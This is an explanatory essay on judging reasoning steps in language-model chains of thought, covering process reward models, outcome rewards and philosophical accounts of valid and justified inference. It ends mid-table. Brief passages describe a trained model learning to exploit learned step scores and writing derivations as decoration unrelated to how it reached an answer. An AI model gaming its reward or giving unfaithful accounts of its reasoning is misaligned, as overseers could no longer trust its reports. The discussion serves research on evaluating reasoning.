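# Judging whether a reasoning step is justified: chains of thought and step-level rewards

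## What a chain of thought is and how its steps are scored

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the model can use its written working when it produces the answer. The full text, from the question to the final answer, is a *trace*. A *step* is one unit of a trace that a grader scores, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph. The grader may be a person, a trained model, a prompted model or a proof checker. People use step scores either to check whether the reasoning is justified or to train the model that wrote it.

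Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, showed their graders problems like this one: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A correct trace might run:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
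6. So x = 14.

Writing this out helps, in theory, because one pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass can run a fixed sequence of operations but cannot easily keep choosing the next operation based on the last result for as long as the problem requires. Intermediate text gets around this limit because the model can record a partial result and then condition on it. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard architecture) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing-machine computation of t(n) steps. This is a reason to expect written steps to matter in general, but it does not show whether the steps in a particular trace did.

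Current reasoning models write far more than six lines. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, collected 931 traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and counted 177,687 steps in them, or about 191 per trace. Much of this text consists of plans, guesses, changes of direction and passages that begin with "wait" or "let me check", rather than inference. Only three of the seventeen kinds of step in Chen and colleagues' taxonomy fall under inference.

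Those counts depend on how one divides a trace into steps. Chen and colleagues cut at blank lines; when they cut a sample of 100 traces by sentence instead, they got about 1.63 times as many units. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to put each step on its own line. *TRACES* (2026) uses line breaks because earlier work did, and leaves a better definition of a step to future work. *StepWiser* (2025) argues that pieces cut at double line breaks, or at "Step 1, Step 2", often contain too little for a judge to evaluate, so it teaches the model to mark off its own steps, each a self-contained part of the solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody has a principled way to determine where one thought ends and the next begins. Code is especially hard to divide, since a line inside a nested block may make no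 sense alone, while a whole function may be too much to score at once. The share of bad steps in a trace can therefore change with the cutting rule even when the reasoning stays the same.

### Outcome rewards and step scores

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for mathematics and code, in which the model takes a question and writes a trace and an answer, a program compares the answer with a reference or runs a set of tests, and the model receives one reward. In the fraction problem, an answer of 14 earns the reward and an answer of 7 does not, regardless of the lines above it.

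Each line in a chain of thought gets its own step score. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcome rewards and step scores. Outcome rewards are reliable, and hard to game if the answer checker is trustworthy, but they are sparse. A model that writes 191 steps and gets a zero receives no direct information about which step went wrong. Step scores help locate the error, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased or badly calibrated, and which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

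In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outcome reward misses, using problems where a program could check every line. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on correct traces, for synthetic school mathematics problems needing at most 15 operations. On problems of lengths seen in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On problems needing 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and were invalid only because some line used the wrong quantities.

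They also trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the words of 10% of the sentences. None of this model's traces passed the check. It still answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces, so outcome scores alone barely distinguish the two.

These percentages come from toy models and can't be assumed to hold for large ones, but the same phenomenon occurs in large models. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8%.

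### The process reward model

A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a trace. In the basic form that Zheng and colleagues give, the score of step t is

r_t = σ( f(x, s_1, …, s_t) ).

Here x is the question, s_1 to s_t are the steps up to and including the one being judged, f is the trained network, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The score r_t is read as the estimated probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps so far. The PRM does not need the rest of the trace.

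Training requires a label y_t for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The usual penalty is −[y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)], which is large for confident mistakes. A score r_t of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 on a good step and about 2.3 on a bad one.

Two PRMs can both give a step 0.8 and be estimating different things, because the meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained the earliest PRM in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their label after each step recorded whether *all* the steps so far were correct, so every step after the first error counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues gave each step its own label, stopped at the first error, and multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution. (Multiplying can give long traces low scores even when every step scores well. For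 example, 191 steps at 0.99 each come out at about 0.15.) Other groups label a step by the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish this from correctness, since a logically correct step need not have a better chance of leading to the right answer.

### Where step scoring came from

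Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in 2022, on grade-school word problems. The methods had similar error rates on final answers. Without reward models, the rate was 23.5% for training on outcomes and 22.3% for training on human-written solutions. The traces behind the right answers differed more. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used final answers directly, at least 12.4% of correctly answered problems had a mistake somewhere in the trace, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. However, the human graders often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average, which falls to 2.1% if both graders had to see a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough. Surprisingly, reinforcement learning against a reward model trained only on final answers cut the trace error to 5.5%, because that reward model's scores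 had come to resemble human judgments of the steps.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed in 2023 with harder competition problems and about 800,000 human step labels, which they released as PRM800K. They used the PRM to pick the best of many sampled solutions. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems, and it beat both an outcome-trained reward model and a majority vote. This result did much to popularise the method. It shows that step scores help find right answers, but because the 78.2% counts only final answers, it is much weaker evidence that the steps in the chosen solutions were good. Lightman and colleagues also did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

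By 2026 Zheng and colleagues could describe a full cycle in which step labels train a process reward model (PRM), the PRM selects answers or supplies rewards, and the improved model writes new traces to label. They describe uses in code, robotics and web agents as well as mathematics. They list the cost of labels and poor transfer between domains as open problems, and they consider PRMs easier to game than outcome reward models. Puduppully and colleagues note that prominent published recipes for training reasoning models, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly use outcome rewards.

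### Valid, sound and justified

All of this leaves open what a "correct" step is. Logic supplies two of the terms one needs, and a three-line argument is enough to show them:

- If the shop is closed, the lights are off.
- The shop is closed.
- So the lights are off.

This is *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A step is *valid*, or truth-preserving, if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. If the shop is open, the step above is still valid but not sound.

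If we swap the last two lines, we infer that the shop is closed because the lights are off. That step is invalid even when the shop really is closed, since a power cut could also turn the lights off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* stresses that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, just as a flawed trace can end in a right answer. It also notes that most logicians hold that validity depends on an argument's form. On that view, "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" needs an extra premise about bachelors, or a definition, before it counts as valid. Traces are full of steps like this, so a grader has to decide how much can be left unstated.

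A step is *justified* if the reasoner is entitled to take it from premises that themselves have support. Justification differs from both validity and soundness. Someone who reads "closed" on the door has good support for the second premise and may justifiably conclude that the lights are off. If the staff forgot to turn the sign round, that step is justified but unsound. If the reasoner instead guesses correctly that the shop is closed, the step is sound but not justified. A valid step can also lack justification. The axioms of set theory imply that four colours suffice for any flat map, so a trace that states the axioms and then the theorem contains a valid step. But mathematicians needed more than a century and a computer to prove the theorem, and those two lines alone don't entitle anyone to conclude it. Philosophers disagree about what does give a reasoner that entitlement, even for modus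 ponens.

Machine-learning papers seldom distinguish between these words. Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed the field's terms and called them "highly unstandardized". They found "validity" used to mean that a step follows from the earlier steps, that it merely doesn't contradict them (a much weaker requirement), or that it is correct in general, for example in its arithmetic. Nwadike and colleagues explain validity as a "sound line of reasoning" and then define it as local correctness plus global consistency. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRM800K as a basis for sorting steps into valid and invalid, although its labellers judged whether each step was correct and reasonable. Even the program that Puduppully and colleagues wrote tests something narrower than logical validity. It checks which quantities a line uses but not the operation that combines them,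 so a "valid" trace can end in a wrong answer.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) defines validity more strictly. A trace is valid only if every conclusion follows logically from the premises selected for it, and every one of those premises is either given at the start or derived earlier. This definition is the exception, so a claim that some share of traces is "valid" is hard to interpret without knowing what check produced the figure.

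### Four questions about any step

It is safer to ask four separate questions about a step than to rely on the single word. These questions don't cover whether the step is useful, which Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, because a justified step can contribute nothing to the answer.

1. Does it follow? In the fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7). If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7, it would not.

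2. Is it small enough? A trace could jump from the statement of the problem straight to x = 14. The conclusion follows, but nothing on the page has earned it, and a step of that kind is a *leap*. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a milder case under the heading of coherence: delete the third step of a good trace, and the fourth may still be deducible from what remains, although a reader can no longer see where it came from.

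3. Are its premises supported? Suppose the model misreads the problem and writes the denominator as 7 − 3x. Every later line can then follow flawlessly, down to x = 14/11. A grader who looks only at the move from one line to the next will pass them all.

4. Did the reasoner rely on it? A model might settle on 14 by some other route and write the algebra as decoration. Nwadike and colleagues treat this as a separate property, faithfulness, and propose a simple test: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes with it. Reading the trace more carefully will not settle the matter, since a decorative derivation and a working one can be identical on the page.

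## Why a valid step can still be unjustified

The sum 13⁵ + 16⁵ is 1,419,869 and 17⁵ is 1,419,857, so the two numbers are close but different. There are at least four ways a trace could reach the conclusion that they differ.

- Full calculation: 13⁵ is 371,293 and 16⁵ is 1,048,576, which add up to 1,419,869. 17⁵ is 1,419,857.
- Last digits: a whole number and its fifth power end in the same digit. So 13⁵ ends in 3, 16⁵ ends in 6 and their sum ends in 9, while 17⁵ ends in 7.
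- Citation: Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, on which xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when x, y, z and n are positive integers and n is greater than 2. The numbers 13, 16, 17 and 5 are a case of this.
- Bare assertion: 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive integers and 5 is greater than 2, so 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵.

All four routes preserve truth, since their conclusion could not have been false. (Logicians who tie validity to form would call the bare assertion valid once the axioms of arithmetic were added to its premises.) But the bare assertion gives no reason to believe its conclusion. A rough estimate would not help either, because the two numbers agree to five significant figures.

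Validity comes very cheaply in mathematics. Prawitz (2024), in *The Validity of Inference and Argument*, points out that if a step only had to follow from its premises, no proof would ever need more than one step. He traces the demand for something more back to Aristotle, who set apart "perfect" syllogisms, those that need nothing beyond their premises to make the conclusion evident. (Prawitz's vocabulary can mislead here. He calls a truth-preserving step "sound" and keeps "valid" for a step that also passes support to its conclusion.)

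### Justified premises and a valid rule

In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian and Williamson debated what more a step needs to be justified. Boghossian, who wrote the first half, starts from an everyday inference. If today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall; today is the 20th; so she is playing there. The calendar and the concert schedule support the premises, and the inference passes that support on to the conclusion. Boghossian asks what relation between the premises and the conclusion makes this possible.

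On the simplest account, an inference justifies its conclusion if the reasoner is justified in believing the premises, that justification does not already depend on being justified in believing the conclusion, and the pattern of inference is valid. Boghossian rejects this account using an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone can be justified in believing that 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive integers and that 5 is greater than 2, without having any view about fifth powers. The pattern that leads from these premises to 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵ is valid because the theorem is true. Someone who simply asserts the conclusion from these premises therefore meets all three conditions, but it would be absurd to say that everyone who did so had drawn a justified conclusion.

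Some reply that only *simple* valid inferences pass justification from premises to conclusion, and Boghossian asks what "simple" means. If it means that the reasoner can easily see that the inference is valid, then the justification depends on seeing this and not on the validity alone. Otherwise, it is unclear why simplicity should matter to justification.

Boghossian draws the same lesson from a well-known case by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people judge that Norman is not justified, and the usual explanation is that he is being irresponsible, because as far as he can tell the belief came from nowhere. Boghossian concludes that justification depends at least partly on being blameless in how one forms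 a belief, and that a reliable method doesn't guarantee this.

### Knowing that the step is valid

A natural proposal is that a step is justified only if the reasoner can know, by reflection alone, that the premises are a good reason for the conclusion. Someone who compares last digits seems to meet this condition, unlike someone who merely asserts the result.

The difficulty with this is old. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a tortoise who challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept a conclusion about the sides of a triangle. The same exchange works with last digits:

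1. The tortoise accepts A, that numbers ending in different digits are different, and B, that 13⁵ + 16⁵ and 17⁵ end in different digits. It does not yet accept Z, that 13⁵ + 16⁵ and 17⁵ are different.
2. Achilles says that Z follows. The tortoise has not accepted that either, so Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z is true.
3. The tortoise grants C. It now has three premises, and a reader could accept all three without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z is true.
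4. The tortoise grants D, and Achilles needs E for the same reason. When the narrator comes back some months later, the tortoise counts a thousand and one steps in the notebook and expects several million more.

Everything Achilles adds is true, and the tortoise accepts all of it, but it still doesn't accept the conclusion, Z. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without first adding a premise that the move is allowed. So a trace cannot repair a gap in its reasoning by adding "this follows logically", because those words, even if true, don't supply the missing steps.

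Boghossian argues that this leads to a circle. Even if a reasoner can simply see that modus ponens is valid in general, she still has to apply that insight to the concert inference. To do so, she must reason that every inference of this form is valid, that this inference has the form, and that it is therefore valid. But that reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so her insight can't entitle her to use the rule unless she is already entitled to use it.

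Granting her insight into the validity of each inference does not help. She would still have to get from "this inference is valid, and I am justified in believing its premises" to "I am justified in drawing its conclusion", and that takes another inference of the same kind. Crispin Wright suggested a reply for defenders of the view, though he didn't endorse it. Seeing that an inference is valid might justify its conclusion *directly*, as seeing a blue sky justifies the belief that the sky is blue. Boghossian answers that the gap is too large. He thinks the case is more like dark clouds, which justify a belief in coming rain only through an inference, even if nobody states it. This answer is weaker than the rest of his argument because, as he admits, it relies on a rough sense of when a gap is too large for direct support, which is very close to what needed explaining.

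If the circle is real, some inferences must justify their conclusions even though the reasoner knows nothing about the rule. Boghossian calls such inferences *blind*. They are a kind of basic inference, a step that someone takes without relying on any further argument or any belief about the rule.

### The aliens and Fermat's rule

Once some steps may be blind, the bare assertion needs a new diagnosis. One can no longer complain that its author has no argument for the rule, because users of modus ponens have none either. Schechter, in *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, makes the problem vivid with a story. Friendly aliens land and admire our buildings, physics and music. Shown Wiles's proof, they are puzzled that anyone went to such trouble, since they have a proof in four lines:

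1. Suppose x, y, z and n are positive integers and n > 2.
2. Then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.
3. So if x, y, z and n are positive integers and n > 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.
4. So no positive integers x, y, z and n with n > 2 satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

The aliens get the second line from the first by a rule that Schechter calls FLT. Whenever they believe that some numbers fit the description in line 1, the rule lets them conclude at once that line 2 is true of those numbers. They use it as a basic rule, without doing any rapid calculation or having a proof. In every other respect they reason as we do.

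Like FLT, modus ponens (MP) necessarily preserves truth. Each rule is basic for those who use it, MP for us and FLT for the aliens, and seems obvious to them. Yet Schechter holds that we are justified in using MP and the aliens are not justified in using FLT, and he asks what explains the difference. Anyone who grants the aliens a little justification still has to explain why we have much more.

He places the fault in the use of the rule. Someone who applies modus ponens to an unjustified belief ends up with another unjustified belief, but their only mistake is the belief they started with, because the inference is fine. An alien who applies FLT to an unjustified belief makes a second mistake by using the rule. A grader can therefore object to the aliens' second line while accepting everything before it.

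The fault also depends on the aliens using FLT as a basic rule. If they used it because they had a proof of it, their reasoning would be fine. This is why citing Wiles differs from bare assertion. Someone who writes "by Fermat's Last Theorem" takes a very small step, from a general statement to one case of it, and the general statement is then a premise that needs support from a proof or good testimony.

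Schechter's stipulation that the aliens do no hidden arithmetic also matters. In a similar example by Sinan Dogramaci, a thinker infers in one step that the first ten decimal digits of π include more odd digits than even ones. Schechter finds that example harder to judge because it is tempting to suppose that the thinker is unconsciously working out the digits. Similarly, when a language model writes 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵ without showing any work, we can't tell from the text whether it did the arithmetic internally.

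Non-deductive steps can also be too big. A rule that went straight from a large body of experimental data to a finished scientific theory would be too big a step, even if careful thought about the data would have led to the same theory.

### Answers that the aliens can match

A good explanation of why a valid step can still be unjustified must name a feature that matters to justification and that modus ponens has but Fermat's Last Theorem lacks. Most of the familiar theories don't name a feature that distinguishes the two.

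Reliability cannot distinguish the two rules, because neither can lead from truth to falsehood. Some theories of knowledge require that a rule could not *easily* have led to a false belief, but both rules meet that requirement too. The same problem affects step labels that record how often a model reaches the right answer after a given step. Such a label would give the aliens' second line the highest score, since a true statement about fifth powers does not harm the calculation that follows it.

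Our inability to avoid using modus ponens doesn't set it apart from FLT, since we can suppose that the aliens are just as unable to stop using FLT. And if reasoners were justified whenever they couldn't be blamed for what they cannot help, they would be justified in using any rule at all, as long as they could not stop using it.

A feeling of obviousness does no better, because applying FLT can feel as obvious to an alien as modus ponens does to us. Schechter also doubts that most reasoning comes with this feeling, since people notice it mainly when they stop to reflect on a simple inference.

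Perhaps we grasp the validity of modus ponens in some way that goes deeper than a feeling. BonJour defends a version of this view, on which a careful thinker can directly grasp that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. Schechter and Boghossian both object that nobody has explained what this grasp is. Boghossian notes that it can't be causal, as in perception, because the meaning of "if" is an abstract object. BonJour suggests that a thought about triangles somehow contains triangularity itself. Boghossian replies that this would be equally true of the beliefs that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and that they add up to 320, so it can't explain why only the first is justified. Even if we can grasp the validity of modus ponens in this way, it is hard to see why the aliens could not grasp the validity of FLT in the same way.

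An appeal to evolution has the same problem, because a species could evolve to use FLT. It also gives the wrong result for creatures that did not evolve. Schechter imagines a civilisation physically like ours that lightning created from swamp gas a century ago. Its members seem as justified in using modus ponens as we are.

The appeal to simplicity has a better chance of separating the two rules, but it has trouble with the second test. The idea is that some statements may follow *directly* from others while the rest follow only through intermediate steps, and that basic rules are justified when they match the direct cases. Schechter compares logic to physics. Some laws of physics are more fundamental than others, but that doesn't entitle anyone to believe them without evidence, and he sees no reason why being logically fundamental should entitle anyone to infer without support.

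One could also hold that nothing explains why modus ponens and a few other rules are good basic rules and FLT is not. Boghossian and Schechter both find this hard to believe. Schechter's best reason is that the good rules share a feature: using them means taking small steps. Gilbert Harman takes a more relaxed view, on which people may keep whatever methods they start with until a specific challenge arises. But this view would wrongly count the aliens as justified, because they start with FLT and never meet a counterexample.

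### Rules built into concepts

Boghossian's own answer starts from what it takes to understand a word. Someone who never inferred "B" from "if A then B" and "A" would not seem to understand "if". Suppose that using this rule, modus ponens, is necessary for having thoughts that contain "if". Then nobody could have gathered reasons for the rule before adopting it, because they could not yet have had the thoughts the rule is about. It seems unfair to blame people for using the rule without those reasons.

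This argument relies on the principle that anyone who has a concept may use any rule built into it, which is false as it stands. The word "boche" was a French term of abuse for Germans in the First World War. Michael Dummett suggested that to have the concept is to be willing to infer that someone is boche from the fact that he is German, and that he is cruel from the fact that he is boche. People clearly had the concept, but having it did not entitle them to conclude that Germans are cruel.

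Rules that preserve truth can still fail to justify a conclusion, so requiring truth preservation in order to exclude "boche" is not enough. Boghossian shows this with an invented word, "flurg". Its rules allow one to infer "e is flurg" from "e is an elliptical equation", and "e can be correlated with a modular form" from "e is flurg". Both rules preserve truth, and together they yield the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, but coining a word does not justify anyone in believing the conjecture. Wiles had to prove an important case of it on his way to Fermat's theorem. The aliens could likewise coin a word that applies to any positive integers x, y, z and n with n > 2, and from which one may infer that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.

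To repair the account, Boghossian calls "flurg" a real but defective concept, because nobody can have it without accepting a substantive claim. A responsible thinker would use a conditional version, which says roughly that *if* some property links elliptical equations to modular forms in this way, then whatever has that property is flurg. Someone could understand that version and still wonder whether the conjecture is true. The word "if" has no conditional version, since stating one would require "if". Nobody can be blamed for not using a version that cannot exist, so reasoning by modus ponens is blameless, unlike reasoning with the aliens' invented word.

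This does separate the two rules, but it has drawn objections. Williamson, in the second half of Boghossian and Williamson's exchange, denies that having a concept requires accepting certain inferences. People with unorthodox views can reject an inference and still have the concept, because they understand the word for it. Schechter repeats Williamson's example of the logician Vann McGee, who does not accept modus ponens in full generality but understands "if" as well as anyone. Cozzo, in *Inference and Compulsion*, argues that even a rule that fixes the meaning of a word need not bind anyone, because one can understand a concept and reject it. Some logicians know that the classical "not" allows one to infer anything from a contradiction, but refuse to draw such inferences because they think the classical "not" is a mistake.

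In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch (2006) object to Boghossian's explanation more than to the verdict. Boghossian assumes that it is wrong to close off open questions and that people are not to blame for what they could not have done otherwise. Schechter and Enoch think his explanation rests on these principles, which have nothing specially to do with meaning. They add that the account covers too little, because we are also entitled to rely on memory and to infer the best explanation of what we observe, and no concept seems to have those methods built into it. Finally, an account based on blamelessness can show at most that we *may* infer by modus ponens. It can't explain why we sometimes must, though the reason is presumably similar.

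Another way to separate good concepts from bad ones is to ask whether they are *conservative*. A concept is conservative if adding it and its rules allows no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. "Boche" fails this test because it lets one infer "Hans is cruel" from "Hans is German". The rule FLT passes the corresponding test for rules because, as Schechter points out, Wiles showed that it adds nothing to ordinary mathematics.

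A leap often just skips many small steps. If none of those steps can lead from truth to falsehood, the leap can't either, so truth-preservation can't distinguish a small step from a leap. Neither can any other property that a whole chain has whenever each of its steps has it. Whatever makes a step small must therefore be a property that a leap can lack even when every step it skips has it.

### Inference as passing on grounds

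For Prawitz, an inference is an act that aims to give its conclusion a *ground*, which in mathematics is a proof. A step is valid in his demanding sense when we can see directly from the meanings of its sentences, without further inference, that given any grounds for the premises, there is a ground for the conclusion.

Modus ponens meets this condition. Prawitz, following Gerhard Gentzen, explains "if A then B" by the standard form of its proof, which is an argument that starts by assuming A and ends with B. Given a proof in this form and a proof of A, we can replace the assumption with the proof of A to get a proof of B. The two proofs already contain everything needed, so finding the proof of B takes no new inference.

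The assertion about fifth powers does not meet this condition. A proof that 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive integers and that 5 is greater than 2 contains no information about 13⁵. To get a ground for the conclusion, one has to multiply out the powers or compare their last digits, and either method takes further inferences. Prawitz would call the assertion *mediately* valid, which means that a chain of directly valid steps connects its premises to its conclusion. He can therefore answer Schechter's question without mentioning blame or feelings, because modus ponens passes on grounds directly, while FLT does so only through a long chain of further inferences.

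This answer depends on the word "directly", which Prawitz admits is vague. Applied strictly, it excludes a good deal, including steps that few readers would object to. For example, if some number is at least as large as every number in a list, then for every number in the list there is a number at least as large. An inference of this form fails Prawitz's condition because finding the ground for its conclusion takes a couple of further inferences. Prawitz also relies on directness to exclude inferences that never fail to pass on a proof only because their premise has none. The claim that x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in positive integers has no proof, so an inference from it to a contradiction is of this kind. Prawitz's condition excludes the inference because the lack of a proof does not appear directly from what the claim means.

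His account is also circular, as he acknowledges. He explains valid inference through grounds, identifies grounds with proofs, and describes proofs as chains of valid inferences. He has tried defining valid arguments first, but thinks this fails. He now treats valid inference and proof as depending on each other and looks for principles that connect them.

Cozzo further objects that people can reason well from mistaken premises, a problem that applies most clearly to earlier or simpler versions of the idea. Someone who believes a false conditional is as bound by modus ponens as someone who believes a true one, but a false premise has no real ground for the inference to pass on. If a shopper is misled by a "closed" sign and concludes that the lights are off, the idea implies that the shopper has made no valid inference, which seems wrong.

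The other objection, which Schechter raises in *Epistemic Characterizations of Validity and Level-Bridging Principles*, is that defining validity as the preservation of knowledge, conclusive evidence or some similar status clashes with familiar rules of logic. The sentence "It is raining and nobody has conclusive evidence that it is" may be true, but nobody could have conclusive evidence for it, because conclusive evidence for the first half would make the second half false. So an inference from the sentence to a contradiction never loses conclusive evidence, and the simple definition counts it as valid. Proof by contradiction then lets us reject the sentence, which proves by logic alone that whenever it rains, somebody has conclusive evidence that it is raining. It is not obvious whether the demand for directness would save Prawitz's present account from cases like this.

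### Rules that reasoners cannot do without

Schechter's own answer is that modus ponens is important and FLT is not. *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, by Enoch and Schechter, develops the idea from Hans Reichenbach's work on induction. On their view, rational thinkers are required to engage in some projects, while others, such as collecting knock-knock jokes, are optional. Thinkers are justified in using a method that is indispensable for succeeding at a required project. Schechter's examples of required projects include explaining the world, predicting important events, planning, deciding how to act, and evaluating one's own thinking.

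Importance is the kind of property the argument about shortcuts required. Each small step in a chain may use a rule we could not do without, but we could easily do without the shortcut, because we can still take the small steps. The aliens don't need a special rule to conclude that 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵, because they can multiply and can work it out in a minute or two with the rules they share with us.

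The view needs several conditions to exclude unwanted rules. Suppose a tobacco company will fund someone's research only if she infers that each tobacco product is harmless. Using that rule would help her explain the world, but she would not be justified in using it. Schechter answers that the thinker must succeed *by* using the rule, not merely as a result of having used it. He then considers three variants of modus ponens, each of which requires a further condition.

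- MP+: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q and also that FLT preserves truth. This rule is at least as useful as modus ponens. Schechter replies that usefulness is not enough. A good rule takes on few commitments beyond those its job requires, and MP+ takes on an extra one.
- MP−: from P, "if P then Q" and "FLT preserves truth", infer Q. This rule is weaker than modus ponens, but anyone who relied on it would find FLT, or at least a belief in FLT, close to indispensable. Schechter replies that one should compare whole packages of rules. The package of MP− and FLT carries more commitments than a package with plain modus ponens.
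- MP*: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q, unless Q is about narwhals. This rule is almost as useful as modus ponens and has even fewer commitments, so the reply to MP+ now seems to count against modus ponens itself. Schechter replies that the exception is ad hoc, and that a good package balances having few commitments against being principled.

A further problem is that no single package is indispensable. One can build ordinary propositional logic from "and" and "not", from "if" and "not", or from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke. Schechter answers that any package will do if it makes success possible, has few enough commitments and is not ad hoc.

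MP* seems the most serious of these cases. Schechter accepts that he owes an account of what makes a rule ad hoc and of why using an ad hoc rule should be irresponsible. Until he has both, "not ad hoc" could end up meaning "the sort of rule we already thought was justified", which would bring back the brute fact he hoped to avoid. He also has no explanation of why some projects are required and others are not. He suggests that this may itself be a brute fact, and says that a brute fact is more believable here than in the case of a rule of inference. He argues for his view mostly by elimination, since every answer has problems and he thinks the problems for the others are worse. That is a fair summary of the dispute as he presents it, but he does not test Prawitz's condition of directness against the aliens, and that condition does at least distinguish the two rules.

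### Whether the size of a step depends on who takes it

Whether a rule is indispensable depends on broad facts about how the reasoner is built and what the world is like. If a step is small when its rule is indispensable, then its size depends on those facts too, and not only on what is written. Schechter accepts this result, though he calls it surprising.

Schechter's view has an odd consequence. Suppose a creature cannot multiply or follow long proofs, and lives in a world where explaining almost anything requires knowing which sums of powers are equal. This creature has no alternative to relying on FLT, so Schechter's conditions seem to allow FLT as one of its justified basic rules. Some people will accept that. Others will feel that the creature is leaping just as the aliens were, and will doubt the view because having no alternative does not make the leap any smaller.

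Prawitz, by contrast, doesn't want an inference to be valid for one person and not for another. By "evident" he means an objective property of the step, independent of anyone's state of mind. His disagreement with Schechter is narrower than it first appears, because Schechter makes justification depend on broad facts about kinds of thinker, and his conclusions are about "thinkers broadly like us". It isn't obvious that a language model is such a thinker, so Schechter's defence of modus ponens and his verdict on Fermat's Last Theorem would need further argument to apply to one.

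Whether a step is justified may also depend on who takes it. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, discusses apparent cases in which two people have the same evidence but would be justified in drawing different inferences from it, only because their competences differ. Suppose two students write "13⁵ + 16⁵ ends in 9" with no working. One is practised at tracking last digits and the other is guessing. Only the first seems entitled to the line. A grader who sees only the page has to decide whose abilities to assume, much as mathematicians do when they leave out steps their readers can fill in.

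A reasoner can also be entitled to a step that isn't valid, when the evidence supports the conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. Every step to an arithmetical truth is valid, so the example below is about what a calculator will do next.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 13⁵ + 16⁵ ends in 9 and 17⁵ ends in 7, so they are different. | 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive integers and 5 > 2, so 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵ (with no calculation, proof or testimony behind it). |
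| Not valid | This calculator got a thousand varied test sums right, so it will get the next one right. | 13⁵ + 16⁵ and 17⁵ agree to five significant figures, so they are equal. |

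## Checking whether a step preserves truth

Traces rarely list the premises of each step, so a grader who wants to check whether a step preserves truth has to reconstruct them first. A workable procedure has three parts:

1. List everything the step uses. This includes earlier lines, facts from the question, and any rule or background fact that the trace leaves unstated.
2. Mark the role of each sentence in the trace. It may be an assertion, a supposition, a guess, a plan or a retraction.
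3. Look for a case in which everything on the list is true and the conclusion is false. If there is one, the step does not preserve truth.

The roles matter because only some sentences can serve as premises. "Let me try factoring" is a plan, so it is neither true nor false. "The answer is probably 6" is a guess, and it cannot serve as a premise until something supports it. "Wait, that's wrong" is a retraction, which removes an earlier line and anything that depended on it. A supposition such as "suppose n is even" can serve as a premise, but what follows from it holds only under that supposition until the trace closes it.

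Proof by contradiction shows why a grader can't simply score each sentence for truth. Here is the standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction:

| Line | Role | Lines used | Supposition in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. | Supposition | None | Line 1 |
| 2. Then p² = 2q², so p is even. | Inference | 1 | Line 1 |
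| 3. So p = 2k for some whole number k, and 4k² = 2q². | Inference | 2 | Line 1 |
| 4. So q² = 2k², and q is even as well. | Inference | 3 | Line 1 |
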